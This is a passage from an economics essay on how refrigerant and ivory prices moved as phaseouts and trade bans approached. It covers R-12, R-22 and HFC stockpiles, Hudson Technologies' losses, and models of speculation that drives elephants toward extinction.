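The legal substitute for R-12 in cars was R-134a, which contains no chlorine and doesn't harm the ozone layer. Carmakers introduced it in a few models in 1992 and had switched almost entirely by 1995. It doesn't work in an unmodified R-12 system, so owners of older cars had to pay for new seals, a new drier, usually new hoses, and a flush to remove the old refrigerant and oil. Lieberman put the average cost at $433, while Phoenix New Times' *A CFC Primer* gave a range of $200 to $800.

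These costs give a rough ceiling on the price of R-12, above which a car's owner would save money by converting to R-134a. Suppose the car will need two more refills of three pounds each before its owner scraps it. A $433 conversion then adds $72 to the cost of each of those six pounds. R-134a itself cost at least $7 a pound in 1994, so the owner should be willing to pay up to about $79 a pound for R-12. With a $200 conversion, the ceiling is about $40.

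The lower ceiling of $40 fits the 1996 retail price quite well. If dealers expected the stock to last two more years and had carrying costs of 12 percent a year, a price rising to $40 should have started at about $32, which is within Boroshok's range of $28 to $40. The fit doesn't prove much, because the $79 ceiling would imply a starting price of $63. But it suggests that the price stopped rising because holders, once it was clear that the stock would last longer than forecast, had less reason to expect the price to reach the ceiling soon.

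Some owners had a much lower ceiling. The Federal Citizen Information Center told consumers that converting might cost little extra if a major part of the system had failed and a mechanic was going to open it up anyway. At an extra $60, the ceiling is only $17 a pound, below every retail price in Boroshok's range. These owners had good reason to convert when a major part failed, so they left the R-12 market a few at a time.

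Even so, conversions seem to have been uncommon. Boroshok reports that mechanics had converted only about 5,000 of some 90 million cars by the end of 1995. According to the Federal Register (2013), EPA estimated that 1.5 percent of the remaining R-12 systems in vehicles were converted in 2003, and by 2013 it expected only 294 respondents to file the paperwork that each conversion requires. R-134a probably reduced demand for R-12 more through new cars than through conversions, because cars built with it never needed R-12.

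### Recycling and scrapped cars

Recycling added little to the supply. EPA's *ODS Refrigerant Reclamation Totals by Year* (2017) shows that specialized firms cleaned and resold 1.68 million pounds of R-12 in 2000, equal to about 6 percent of the 27 million pounds that Americans used in a year in the late 1990s. These totals don't appear to include refrigerant that repair shops recovered and put back into customers' cars, but a car with a leak often arrived with little left to recover.

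The bigger change was that the cars disappeared. The sales manager quoted by Powell expected the vast majority of R-12 cars to be off the road by 2002, which was probably too early. But the trend is clear from the amount of R-12 that reclaimers handled, which fell to 0.59 million pounds in 2005 and to 0.16 million in 2016, 91 percent below the 2000 level. Once a car was scrapped, nobody had to buy R-12 for it again, and any refrigerant still in it could go to someone else.

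Lower demand would normally bring down the price, but supply was shrinking too, and the remaining users are probably less sensitive to price. A restorer with a valuable old car may need three pounds, about $100 at the distributor's quote of $34 a pound. He would gladly pay that to keep the car original, but he doesn't need much more. A large holder who waited for the price to rise further would have found fewer and fewer customers.

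### Lieberman's forecast

In June 1994, Lieberman predicted that the phaseout would cost owners of existing vehicles $28 to $42 billion over ten years. He assumed that 140 million vehicles would each need two more repairs or refills, each costing $100 to $150 more than before.

The assumption about price was reasonable. Three pounds of R-12 cost $84 to $120 at 1996 retail prices, before labor. The Manhattan shop had raised its charge from $100 to at least $300 by the summer of 1995, partly to cover training and recycling equipment.

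Lieberman probably assumed too many services. Two for each of 140 million vehicles over the decade comes to 28 million a year, yet he put the usual number at about 20 million. The EPA-commissioned estimate implies that vehicles used about 22 million pounds of refrigerant a year in the late 1990s, enough for only 7.5 million full refills. Even at $40 a pound, that would cost $900 million a year, about a third of his low estimate. Labor and leak repairs would add to this, so we can't determine the total from the refrigerant cost alone. But if there were 90 million cars to service, as Boroshok's figure suggests, Lieberman's method gives $18 to $27 billion.

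Lieberman was right that few owners would convert their cars unless R-12 became extremely expensive or ran out. In his later paper *Doomsday Déjà vu*, he still called the costs of the ozone treaty substantial. Forecasts of the added cost of new cars, which he had left out of his total, were further off. In 1993, carmakers expected the CFC rules to add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a new car, but by 1997 the estimated cost was $40 to $400, according to The American Prospect.

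## R-22 refrigerant, a stockpile that outgrew demand

R-22 was the main refrigerant in American home air conditioners until 2010, and many supermarkets used it too. It is a hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC). HCFCs harm the ozone layer much less than R-12, a CFC, does, and regulators had accepted them as temporary substitutes for CFCs. When R-22's phaseout came, people in the trade remembered that R-12 had doubled in price in 1996, and many bought early. The price of R-22 also doubled, but it peaked in the summer of 2017, two and a half years before production for the US market ended. By the last year of production, the price had fallen by half.

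### Ten years' notice

According to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2014), the agency had planned to restrict R-22 since 1993. From January 1, 2010, companies could put newly made R-22 only into equipment manufactured before that date, so demand came from replacing refrigerant that leaked from older machines, whose number was bound to fall.

EPA also gave companies yearly allowances to make or import R-22. Allowances lapsed at the end of the year, so a company that expected a shortage couldn't save them, but it could use them to make or import R-22 and store it. EPA allowed about 51 million pounds in 2014, 22 million in 2015 and roughly 4.5 million less each year after that, which left about 4 million for 2019 and nothing from 2020. R-22 already in the country stayed legal to sell and to use in old equipment.

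The price rose despite the long notice because quotas shrank for years before the ban. Factories couldn't keep up with early buying, and buyers bid against each other.

### The price from 2011 to 2025

The trade website RefrigerantHQ followed the price of the usual 30-pound cylinder in RefrigerantHQ's *2018 R-22 Refrigerant Pricing Predictions*, RefrigerantHQ's *R-22 and the Close of Summer* and RefrigerantHQ's *R-22 Refrigerant June 2019 Update* (2019). Hudson Technologies, a New York company, cleans used refrigerant for resale and believes it is the largest US firm that does so. It gave investors a price per pound in Hudson Technologies' *HDSN Q3 2017 Earnings Call* (2017), Hudson Technologies' *HDSN Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Hudson Technologies' *HDSN Q2 2018 Earnings Call* (2018) and Hudson Technologies' *HDSN Q4 2018 Earnings Call* (2019), and in a press release, Hudson Technologies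 (2020). The most recent figure is the weakest. It comes from a consumer cost guide by Mazzola, in *What is a fair price for R-22 refrigerant?*

| Date | Per pound | Per 30-pound cylinder | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $4.50 | $135 | A comment to EPA |
| 2015 | $10 | $300 | RefrigerantHQ |
| 2016 | $15 | $450 | RefrigerantHQ |
| Summer 2017 | $20–23 | $600–700 | RefrigerantHQ |
| About November 2017 | $16–17 | $480–510 | Hudson Technologies |
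| May 2018 | $11–12 | $330–360 | Hudson Technologies |
| August 2018 | $10–11 | $300–330 | Hudson Technologies |
| March 2019 | $9 | $270 | Hudson Technologies |
| June 2019 | Under $10 | Under $300 | RefrigerantHQ |
| March 2020 | Over $10 | Over $300 | Hudson Technologies |
| 2024–25 | $50–80 | $1,500–2,400 | Mazzola |

The 2017 peak came during the second boom in R-22 prices. Hudson Technologies (2012) told its shareholders that the price had already jumped in early 2012, when EPA cut the permitted supply by about 45 percent from the 2011 level. In April 2013 EPA issued more allowances than the trade expected, and several companies told the agency that the price then fell 50 to 60 percent from that year's peak.

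Other refrigerants also got cheaper after 2017. RefrigerantHQ's *Refrigerant Pricing Alert* (2019) gives prices for R-410A, the usual refrigerant in new home air conditioners, which no US quota restricted at the time. Between the fall of 2017 and February 2019, the price of a cylinder of R-410A fell 60 percent, from $140 to $56, while R-22 fell 45 percent, from $550 to about $300. By the formula used for the leaf blowers, R-22's premium over R-410A grew by about 36 percent even as its price fell. R-410A is an unreliable comparison because its price had been fluctuating with supplies from China. Still, much of R-22's fall may have had little to do with the R-22 stockpile.

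### Why people paid $600

In its predictions for 2018, RefrigerantHQ thought a cylinder might cost $800 to $900 when production ended in 2020. With carrying costs of 12 percent a year, a buyer who expected that price could justify paying $600 to $680 in mid-2017, about what buyers paid. According to RefrigerantHQ's *The Falling Price of R-22* (2018), contractors bought at $500 or $600 to avoid paying $700 or $800 later, and hoped for a better margin on their repairs.

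On a call in May 2018, when R-22 sold for $11 to $12 a pound, Hudson's chief executive, Kevin Zugibe, still expected the price to reach about $30 in the long run. He cited the phaseout of CFCs such as R-12, when prices had also risen unevenly. An analyst asked why the price wasn't rising already, with production due to end in a year and a half. Zugibe blamed cold weather and distributors who had lost money the year before.

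Public data pointed to a shortage. At the end of 2013, nine large companies held about 119 million pounds of R-22. Allowances for 2014 to 2019 added about 116 million. Reclaimers supplied perhaps another 50 million over those six years, judging by EPA's *Refrigerant Reclamation Summary 2000-2022* (2023). The total was about 285 million pounds.

Use is harder to estimate. For 2013, production, imports, reclaimed refrigerant and the change in the nine companies' stocks add up to about 66 million pounds. EPA expected demand of 50 million pounds in 2020, and Hudson Technologies later lowered that estimate to 40 million. If use declined evenly from 66 million pounds in 2013 to 40 million in 2020, it totaled about 318 million pounds from 2014 to 2019. At that rate the stock should have run out in the spring of 2019, but the price reached its lowest point in years that spring.

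So either machines used less R-22 than estimated, or people outside the nine companies held more. If use was only 10 percent lower each year, the stock would have just lasted until 2020, and at 20 percent lower, about 30 million pounds would have been left.

### What EPA knew about the stock

In August 2013 EPA used its Clean Air Act powers to ask nine producers, importers, distributors and reclaimers how much R-22 they had held at the end of each year since 2008. The total was about 137 million pounds at the end of 2011 and 113 million a year later. A second request produced the 119 million for 2013. EPA had earlier guessed that the whole industry held between 50 and 100 million pounds, so these nine companies alone held more than the top of its range. EPA published the combined total only in March 2014, after rejecting two companies' claim that it was confidential.

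EPA had first proposed allowances for 2015 to 2019 that started at about 30 million pounds and fell evenly to zero in 2020. Partly because the stockpile was so large, it chose to start at 22 million instead, less than a quarter of its own modeled estimate of what old equipment would need in 2015. Sixteen commenters wanted less, and most of them wanted no allowances at all. EPA refused because businesses had long planned on allowances through 2019, and because a sudden stop might push owners into hasty conversions, often to gases that warm the climate more than R-22 does. It also wanted some stock to last past 2020 so that people could keep their old machines running.

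The lower starting point removed about 24 million pounds of new supply over five years, equal to a fifth of what the nine companies held. The large private stock had prompted a tighter rule, which then made the stock more valuable, a loop of the kind McLaren modeled for crops. Hudson, which had an interest in this outcome, was among the companies that asked for smaller allowances or none. Zugibe later told investors that the company had worked hard to get EPA to send the letters.

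EPA hoped that publishing the total would moderate price spikes, but by 2017 the price had doubled. The count left out wholesalers, contractors and building owners. EPA knew this but thought the trend among the nine was a good enough guide. It also argued that refrigerant a supermarket keeps for its own coolers is more like refrigerant already inside a machine, since the supermarket doesn't plan to sell it. But a supermarket that replaces its coolers no longer needs its reserve and may sell it.

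### Whether EPA caused the glut

Much of the trade thought there was too much R-22. A columnist in ACHR News described a meeting in Washington at which producers, distributors, reclaimers and environmental advocates all agreed on this. He blamed the allowances for 2013 and 2014, which were about 33 million pounds larger than people had anticipated. Reclaimers told EPA that low prices had ruined their business. One said the price it could pay for used refrigerant had dropped as low as $1 a pound, and another had stopped adding capacity.

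The dates don't fully support the charge. The nine companies already held 137 million pounds at the end of 2011, more than a year before EPA issued the disputed rule. In 2013, the first full year of complaints, their stock grew by only about 6 million pounds. EPA noted that this roughly equaled a special batch of allowances it had issued on top of the main allocation.

But EPA's rule probably kept an existing surplus from shrinking. Without the extra 33 million pounds, the stock might have been up to a quarter smaller by the end of 2014. The true difference would have been smaller, because scarcity would have raised the price of R-22 and led more owners to switch to substitutes.

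In the same comments, companies disagreed about how high prices affect reclamation. Most reclaimers said that a high price brings in more used refrigerant because contractors get paid more for it. Polar Technologies, another company in the trade, found no such link in its own analysis. It said that when the price jumped, contractors bought cylinders and stored them, and reclamation fell. If that is right, part of what looked like demand during the 2012 boom was hoarding. The rough calculation that puts use at 66 million pounds for 2013 puts it at close to 90 million for 2012, and leaks are very unlikely to have fallen by a quarter in one year.

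### How the surplus came out

Producers raised their prices at the start of the 2017 season. According to Hudson Technologies, one of them then sold heavily in the first quarter, leaving customers well supplied before the summer. May and early June were cool in the North and Northeast, where much of the demand comes from.

High prices had also driven customers to substitutes, mostly blends of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that a technician can put into an R-22 system. EPA objected to calling them "drop-in" substitutes because the system often needs a new lubricant, new gaskets or different valve settings, and may cool less well afterward. But Zugibe acknowledged that some contractors used them to offer a cheaper job. Substitutes took about 20 percent of the market in the 2013 boom, shrank to single digits when R-22 got cheaper, and reached about 30 percent in 2017. They limited how high the price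 of R-22 could go, and that limit probably fell when HFC prices fell in 2018.

Owners also scrapped old units, which reduced demand more steadily, as had happened with R-12 cars. But Hudson cited a JPMorgan estimate that 50 million R-22 air conditioners were still running in 2019. Demand of 40 million pounds a year was less than a pound per air conditioner on average.

Distributors who had stocked up on R-22 at the top of the market in 2017 earned poor margins on it, and the next spring they bought only what they needed immediately. A distributor who normally keeps three months' supply and decides to keep one can sell for two months without ordering anything, so orders to Hudson fell even though air conditioners leaked as much as before. RefrigerantHQ's *Thoughts on R-22 & Next Month’s Phaseout* (2019) describes other holders panicking and unloading their inventory, which pushed the price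 down further.

### Hudson's losses

Hudson made its largest purchase in October 2017, just after the peak. It paid about $209 million, mostly borrowed, for Airgas-Refrigerants, a rival distributor and reclaimer. Hudson's inventory was worth $63.8 million just before the deal and $172.5 million at the end of the year. Hudson Technologies' *Form 10-K* for 2018 covers the period after the purchase.

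| 2018 | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 166.5 |
| Cost of sales before write-downs | −138.0 |
| Write-down of inventory | −35.9 |
| Selling and administrative costs | −32.3 |
| Amortization | −3.0 |
| Interest | −14.8 |
| Tax benefit | 1.7 |
| Net loss (differs from the sum by rounding) | −55.7 |

The write-down had two parts. Accounting rules had required Hudson to record the stock it acquired with Airgas-Refrigerants at its October 2017 market value, which was higher than what Airgas had paid. Hudson wrote off $17.6 million of that mark-up when prices fell. The filing describes the marked-up stock as R-22, so this part of the loss seems to come from R-22 alone. The other $18.3 million covered "certain gases", which Hudson didn't name. HFC prices had fallen by about 40 percent between the first and second quarters, so HFCs probably account for some of it. R-22 was therefore responsible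 for between about half and all of the $35.9 million.

Much of the remaining loss came from the acquisition and its debt. Interest cost $14.8 million, up from $3.2 million in 2017, and one-time charges, mostly for the merger, added $6.1 million. Hudson also took an $11.3 million charge because it could no longer count on having enough future profit to use its tax losses. Without that charge, the net loss would have been about $44 million. Excluding the acquired business, revenue fell by $42 million, and Hudson attributed $33 million of that to lower selling prices across its refrigerants.

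The debt also made it hard to wait for a recovery. Hudson's main loan required it to keep its debt below 4.75 times its yearly earnings before interest, taxes and similar items, but at the end of 2018 the ratio was 11.8. The lenders waived the limit but charged fees and raised the interest rate by three percentage points, to 10.25 points above the benchmark rate. Holding refrigerant therefore became more expensive while its price was falling. Hudson sold refrigerant and paid down its debt, and by the end of 2018 its inventory was worth $102 million. The write-down accounted for slightly more than half of the decline since 2017, and sales accounted for most of the rest.

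In 2019 Hudson wrote off another $9.2 million, lost $25.9 million overall and cut its inventory by a further 42 percent. It began 2020, the first year without new R-22 production, with much less stock than it had bought in preparation.

### After production ended

The shortage did not come at once. In March 2020 R-22 cost a little over $10 a pound, about a third of what RefrigerantHQ had predicted. Reclaimers were supposed to replace the factories, but the amount they processed fell from 9.4 million pounds in 2016 to 7.2 million in 2020 and 5.7 million in 2022. If demand was close to 40 million pounds a year, old stock must have covered most of it for several years.

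Mazzola's figures suggest that the price eventually rose far above its 2017 peak. Someone who paid $600 for a cylinder in 2017 and sold it for $1,500 to $2,400 about seven and a half years later earned 13 to 20 percent a year, which would cover most estimates of the carrying cost. But these are a consumer guide's estimates of what buyers pay, and a contractor selling a few old cylinders would get less. At $50 a pound, R-22 would cost several times as much as HFCs, so most owners of a leaking system would have good reason to convert or replace it. The figure may reflect a small market of people buying a pound or two at a time.

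If the price did rise that much, the people who hoarded R-22 in 2017 were right that a shortage would come but expected it too soon. A contractor who had already paid for a few cylinders could wait for it, but Hudson could not because it had to meet its loan covenants.

### HFCs, the next phasedown

HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but many warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The European Union began reducing their supply in 2015. According to the European Commission (2020), prices of the most common high-warming HFCs barely changed in 2015 and 2016. They started to rise in mid-2017 and peaked in early 2018 at 6 to 13 times their original level, then fell. The initial two years of stable prices are consistent with buyers having stocked up before the quotas and then using the surplus, though prices alone can't confirm it.

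The United States began its own phasedown in 2022. Early that year, Hudson Technologies (2022) pointed to Europe and told investors that HFC prices could double from their 2021 level within a few years. Its reported gross margin had already risen to 54 percent, from 27 percent a year earlier, because it was selling refrigerant it had bought before prices rose (Hudson Technologies, *HDSN Q1 2022 Earnings Call*, 2022).

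The HFC boom also faded. HFCs cost about $8 a pound in the third quarter of 2025, according to Hudson Technologies (2025). Barchart's *Hudson Technologies (NASDAQ:HDSN) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales* (2026) reported that the company was still complaining of a "continued trough" in their prices in mid-2026. But $8 is more than three times the February 2019 price of R-410A, which was $56 for a cylinder that normally holds 25 pounds, or about $2.25 a pound.

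Low prices four years into a phasedown suggest that supply still covers demand, but they don't show how much of that supply comes from stockpiles. HFC users can also get more refrigerant under the same limit by switching to types that warm the climate less, an option R-22 users lacked. EPA's *2022 HFC Data Hub* measures production and imports against the limit by their warming effect instead of their weight. R-404A, a common supermarket refrigerant, warms the climate almost twice as much per pound as R-407A, so a supplier that switches from R-404A to R-407A can sell nearly twice as many pounds under the same quota.

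## Ivory, where bans reached the old stock too

A contractor who overpaid for R-22 in 2017 could still sell it later, but ivory owners could not count on that, because many ivory bans also restrict the sale of old ivory and exempt only certain pieces. In China, the largest market, the price of raw tusks fell by almost two-thirds in the three years before the government closed the first carving factories.

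### The bans and what they left saleable

In 1989, the members of CITES, the treaty that governs international trade in endangered species, banned international commercial trade in African elephant ivory from 1990. They had already banned trade in Asian elephant ivory. The treaty exempts "pre-Convention" ivory, which was acquired before its rules first applied to the species in the mid-1970s. Owners with a certificate can still send this ivory abroad if both the exporting and importing countries allow it.

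The 1989 decision left trade inside each country to its own government. CITES later let some African governments sell tusks from their stores, which came from elephants that had died naturally or that officials had killed to control them. Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe sold ivory to Japan in 1999. In 2008 they and South Africa auctioned 62 tonnes to China and 45 tonnes to Japan, as Hsiang and Sekar (2016) recount in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*

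Domestic bans came later. A US rule of July 2016 ended most sales across state lines, but it exempts antiques at least 100 years old and some manufactured items with less than 200 grams of ivory. *Revisiting China's Ivory Markets in 2017* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2017) reports that China closed 67 ivory factories and shops by the end of March 2017 and scheduled the other 105 to stop by the end of that year. *China's Ivory Market after the Ivory Trade Ban in 2018* (Xiao, 2018) explains that Chinese owners may still give their ivory away, bequeath it or lend it to a museum once officials have marked it. The government also allowed for licensed auctions of authenticated antiques. Britain's Ivory Act took effect in June 2022. It exempts items from before 1947 that are less than 10 percent ivory, musical instruments from before 1975 that are less than 20 percent ivory, and small portrait miniatures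 and outstandingly important works from before 1918. It also lets museums buy ivory.

The rules for selling the same object can therefore differ among the three countries. Under US federal law, the owner of a solid ivory chess set carved in 1910 could sell it as an antique if he could prove its age. In Britain he would need a museum as the buyer or an expert's finding that the set is outstandingly important. In China he could lawfully sell it only at a licensed auction.

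### Why a ban on sales lowers the price

Suppose a buyer would get pleasure worth $50 a year from an ivory carving and plans to sell it for $700 after five years. At 8 percent interest, the pleasure is worth about $200 today and the resale about $476, so he would pay up to about $676.

If he expects the government to ban new carving but still allow resale, he may expect to resell the piece for $1,000 instead of $700, and would pay up to about $880 today. If he expects a ban on all sales, the piece has no resale value and is worth only $200 to him. The price therefore changes as soon as people expect a ban, rising if they think resale will stay legal and falling if they think it won't.

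The price need not fall as far as $200. The carving is still worth $625 (the value of $50 a year forever) to someone who plans to keep it for life. If there are enough such buyers to take everything dealers want to sell before the deadline, the price holds up fairly well. An owner can also sell illegally, at a discount for the risk. But most holders get no pleasure from raw tusks, and almost all the tusks' value comes from resale.

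Pieces that qualify for an exemption could gain value because competing pieces have left the legal market. In Britain, this would favor a piano from 1970 over one from 1980, and it makes proof of age valuable.

### China's prices from 2014 to 2018

Lucy Vigne and Esmond Martin compiled the best-known ivory price series for the campaign group Save the Elephants. They visited shops and carving factories in Beijing, Shanghai and six other Chinese cities in 2015, and updated the wholesale prices in early 2017. Save the Elephants' *Dramatic Changes in China's Ivory Trade* (2017) summarizes their results. *China's ivory ban sparks dramatic drop in prices across Asia* (Larsson 2017) reports the prices that traders offered to Wildlife Justice Commission investigators posing as buyers in Hanoi, where most of the demand for carved ivory comes from mainland China. The last two rows of the table come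 from the wildlife trade monitoring group TRAFFIC.

| Date | Place | Raw ivory, dollars per kilogram | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2014 | China | 2,100 | Save the Elephants |
| 2015 | Hanoi | 1,322 | Larsson |
| November 2015 | China | 1,100 | Save the Elephants |
| October 2016 | Hanoi | 750 | Larsson |
| February 2017 | China | 730 | Save the Elephants |
| February 2017 | Hanoi | 660 | Larsson |
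| First half of 2017 | China | 873–1,165 | Xiao |
| December 2017 | Smuggled to China from Vietnam | 728 | Xiao |

The starting price of $2,100 may be too high. Many press reports said the price had tripled since 2010, but Stiles (2015), in *China faces a conservation challenge*, a review of Vigne and Martin's earlier report, points out that the 2010 price came from Fuzhou, where demand was weak, and the 2014 price from Beijing. Legal prices that Stiles collected for 2014 ranged from $484 to $1,625. Larsson describes a trader who turned down $650 a kilogram from a carving factory in Guangzhou around 2014, then sold four tusks to Hong Kong for $400 a kilogram in 2017. That is a drop of 38 percent, compared with 65 percent in Vigne and Martin's series.

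The last two rows also need care. Xiao reports that the price of raw ivory fell by 17 to 38 percent between the first half of 2017 and the end of the year. The later price is one Vietnamese seller's offer for tusks from an 800-kilogram stock, though it matched the value that Chinese customs put on recent seizures. The offer is also almost identical to Vigne and Martin's figure for February 2017, so joining the two series would suggest that the price hadn't changed since then.

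### How much of the fall came from the ban

Save the Elephants gives several reasons for the fall. China's economy had slowed, so fewer people could afford luxuries. An anti-corruption campaign discouraged businessmen from giving ivory to officials. The government was making firmer promises to close the trade, and campaigners were telling buyers about the killing of elephants.

The timing only partly fits the ban. China published its timetable on December 30, 2016, but $1,000 of the $1,370 fall had happened by November 2015. Earlier in 2015, Presidents Xi and Obama had jointly promised to close their domestic markets, so the ban could explain some of the drop before November. It is less likely to explain any drop in 2014.

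Mammoth ivory, which people dig out of the Russian tundra, looks similar to elephant ivory and stayed legal. Vigne and Martin found that its price still fell, from $1,900 in 2014 to $1,400 in 2015 and $730 by early 2017. By the formula used for the leaf blowers, elephant ivory had lost 29 percent relative to mammoth ivory by late 2015, but only about 10 percent by February 2017. Most of the fall in elephant ivory's price since 2014 therefore seems to have come from something that affected both kinds, such as the slowdown or the anti-corruption campaign.

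The comparison is imperfect because the ban probably affected the price of mammoth ivory too. Some shops switched from elephant to mammoth ivory as the ban approached, which should have supported the mammoth price and made the ban's effect look larger than it was. But dealers also passed off illegal elephant ivory as mammoth, and if they expected the police to inspect both more closely, the ban would have lowered both prices. *African elephant poaching rates correlate with local poverty* uses the mammoth price as a proxy for the black-market price of elephant ivory, assuming that the two move together.

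Oversupply is another possibility. Stiles told Larsson that there was now so much raw ivory available that most people wouldn't pay higher prices, and that he saw no decline in poaching.

Shop discounts are better evidence that the deadline mattered. Zhao and colleagues visited 60 licensed shops that had until the end of 2017 to sell their ivory, and found 23 offering discounts, most often around 30 percent. Owners of assault rifles and R-12 had no reason to discount their stock before their cut-off dates.

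After the ban, retail prices in the illegal market hardly changed. Xiao found that bangles were 9 percent cheaper in 2018 than in 2017, while pendants cost about the same per gram. These prices cover only about the first six months of the ban. TRAFFIC found 30 percent fewer outlets selling ivory illegally, although it had visited more markets. Smugglers were still moving ivory in bulk in 2019, when three seizures in China, Singapore and Vietnam came to more than 25 tonnes, according to *Assessing the integration of social marketing principles in ivory demand management interventions*.

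Some holders had bet on higher prices. Vigne and Martin reported in 2014 that investors were buying raw tusks because they expected tighter restrictions and because governments were destroying their own stockpiles. Stiles thought this speculation was helping to drive poaching. In early 2016 a trader in Vietnam told investigators that a few rich Chinese dealers were holding back ivory to push up the price. These people seem to have expected a shortage like the one in machine guns. A buyer who paid the average Hanoi price in 2015 and sold at $582, the price Xiao's Vietnamese seller asked for delivery inside Vietnam, would have lost 56 percent before interest.

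### When expected scarcity kills the elephants

Speculation in ivory also affects its future supply, because poachers can kill more elephants for their tusks until none are left, whereas nobody can make more pre-1986 machine guns. Kremer and Morcom (1996) showed in *Elephants* that expectations of either survival or extinction can therefore be self-fulfilling.

The simplest version of their model covers two years. Suppose 97 elephants are left and it costs a poacher $1,000 to get one pair of tusks. Buyers want 50 pairs a year at $1,000, 48 at $1,100 and 46 at $1,200. Traders' only cost of storing tusks is 10 percent interest.

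If everyone expects next year's price to be $1,000 again, nobody stores ivory. Poachers kill 50 elephants, and the other 47 have, say, 4 calves. That leaves 51, enough to supply next year's 50 buyers at $1,000, so the expectation was right and the herd just survives.

Now suppose everyone expects the elephants to disappear. Traders buy tusks to store, and poachers kill all 97 elephants in the first year, so no calves are born. At $1,000 a pair in the first year and $1,100 in the second, buyers would have taken 98 pairs in total. Only 97 exist, so both prices end up slightly higher. The traders' expectation also proves correct, and the 10 percent price rise between the years covers their interest.

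In general, extinction is possible if

x < D(c) + D((1 + r)c)

and survival is possible if

x − D(c) + B(x − D(c)) > D(c)

Here x is the number of elephants at the start, c the cost of poaching one, r the interest rate, D(p) the number buyers want at price p, and B the number of births in the surviving herd. When both conditions hold, the outcome depends on expectations.

A higher cost of storage makes extinction harder. At 20 percent interest, traders would need $1,200 a pair in the second year, and at that price buyers want only 46 pairs. Total demand over the two years is then 96 pairs, and anyone who stored tusks in the hope of extinction would be left with a pair he couldn't sell at a profit. Kremer and Morcom suggest that the 1989 trade ban may have helped in this way by making ivory riskier to hold.

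A government stockpile can also prevent extinction. If the government owns two pairs of tusks and everyone believes it would sell them if the herd collapsed, traders face a supply of 99 pairs and demand for 98. Speculation no longer pays, and the government may never have to sell. According to Morcom and Kremer's published version of *Elephants* (2000), the cheapest policy may be a promise of very tough protection once the herd falls below some number. A government whose promises nobody believes can use a stockpile instead. Its threat to sell is credible because it has no reason to keep its ivory once the species is dying out.

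Kremer and Morcom point out an important limit of the model, which assumes that buyers use the good up, as they do with powdered rhino horn. Ivory lasts, so private owners will store any tusks a government sells anyway, and the government has little reason to wait. They add that ivory isn't perfectly durable and raw tusks aren't a perfect substitute for finished carvings. An earlier version of the model also allowed both outcomes for durable goods.

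The price history Kremer and Morcom cite fits their model only loosely. After inflation, raw ivory rose from $7 a pound in 1969 to $52 in 1978 (about 25 percent a year), then to only $66 by 1989 (about 2 percent a year). The African elephant population roughly halved between 1981 and 1989, and dealers in Hong Kong were stockpiling, so under the storage condition the price should have risen at the rate of interest in those years. The fall in prices after the trade ban fits better. Kremer and Morcom say most economists didn't predict it, because the crackdown cut supply as well as demand. In their model, better protection means more ivory later, which lowers the price today. The ban on sales would also have lowered the price, so we can't tell from the fall which explanation is right.

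De Alessi (2004), in *An Ivory-Tower Take on the Ivory Trade*, objected that the model has little to do with real conservation because it considers only what governments can do. He argued that elephants do better when private owners have a reason to protect them, and that this requires making elephants more valuable rather than less. Kremer (2004), in *Response to De Alessi*, restated the argument that storable goods taken from open land behave differently from fish, which nobody can hoard for long.

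Their disagreement depends largely on whether anyone can own elephants in practice. The 1996 paper had already concluded that private protection was profitable in only a few areas, because elephants roam over huge territories and ordinary fences don't stop them. De Alessi is right that an expected high price is a reason to keep elephants alive where owners can keep poachers out, but on open land it is a reason to shoot them before someone else does.

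### Speculators who would profit from extinction

In Kremer and Morcom's model, each trader is too small to affect the outcome alone. A trader rich enough to buy up a large share of the ivory could cause extinction on purpose, and would profit if he already owned a stockpile. Kremer and Morcom mention a possible case from Zimbabwe, where officials had sawn off rhinos' horns to protect the animals, but poachers killed them anyway. A wildlife official suggested that the loss of the country's rhinos would raise the value of stockpiles abroad. But the poachers may have wanted the stumps of the horns, or to avoid tracking the same hornless animals again.

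Mason, Bulte and Horan (2012), in *Banking on extinction*, modeled a speculator who starts with a large stockpile and competes with poachers. He can keep them out of the market by timing his sales to hold prices down, or he can deplete the wild population so that little is left to poach. Which strategy is more profitable depends on how many animals there are and how much he has stored. Mason and colleagues applied the model to black rhinos and concluded that pursuing extinction would probably be profitable if the current speculators could collude.

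They also found that low interest rates and fast-breeding animals favor extinction, contrary to the usual view. Low interest rates reduce the cost of waiting for the high price, as in Kremer and Morcom's example. A fast-breeding herd presumably means more competition for the speculator later. McLaren's large speculators stored less than small ones would, but they dealt in crops and couldn't stop the next year's harvest.

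These models show that such a strategy could pay, and not that anyone has followed it.

### What radiocarbon dating says about hoards

If traders had been hoarding tusks in Africa for years, some of the ivory leaving the continent should be old. In *Radiocarbon dating of seized ivory confirms rapid decline in African elephant populations*, Cerling, Barnette and colleagues (2016) tested this on 231 pieces of ivory from 14 seizures between 2002 and 2014, each of at least half a ton.

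Nuclear tests in the early 1960s nearly doubled the amount of carbon-14 in the air, and it has fallen steadily since. Plants absorb the carbon, elephants eat the plants, and the newest layer of a tusk records the level at the time of death. Cerling and colleagues sampled that layer, inside the hollow base of the tusk. To convert carbon levels into dates, they measured elephant hairs of known age and fitted a line:

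carbon-14 level = 11.09197 − 0.0049928 × year

A tusk with a level of 1.05 therefore came from an elephant that died in early 2011.

About 90 percent of the pieces came from elephants that had died less than three years before the seizure. Only one piece was more than six years old, and it was about 19. Ivory from East Africa moved fastest, with 35 percent of it seized within a year of the elephant's death, compared with 8 percent from the region where Cameroon, Gabon and Congo meet. If the shipments had drawn on stockpiles from before the trade ban, many pieces should have been over a decade old.

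This is good evidence that large shipments came from recent poaching. It is weaker evidence about hoards in Asia, because a tusk that reached a Chinese warehouse in 2008 and stayed there would not turn up in a seized shipment. The investors Vigne and Martin described could have been storing ivory that was new when they bought it.

Cerling, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *14-Carbon demonstrates that some illegal ivory is being taken from government stockpiles*, dated ivory from four seizures made between 2017 and 2019. Most of it was again recent, but a large share of one seizure was over 30 years old. Ivory can evidently be taken from official stockpiles, which weakens the case for holding a stockpile as a threat against speculators.

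### Old ivory as cover for new

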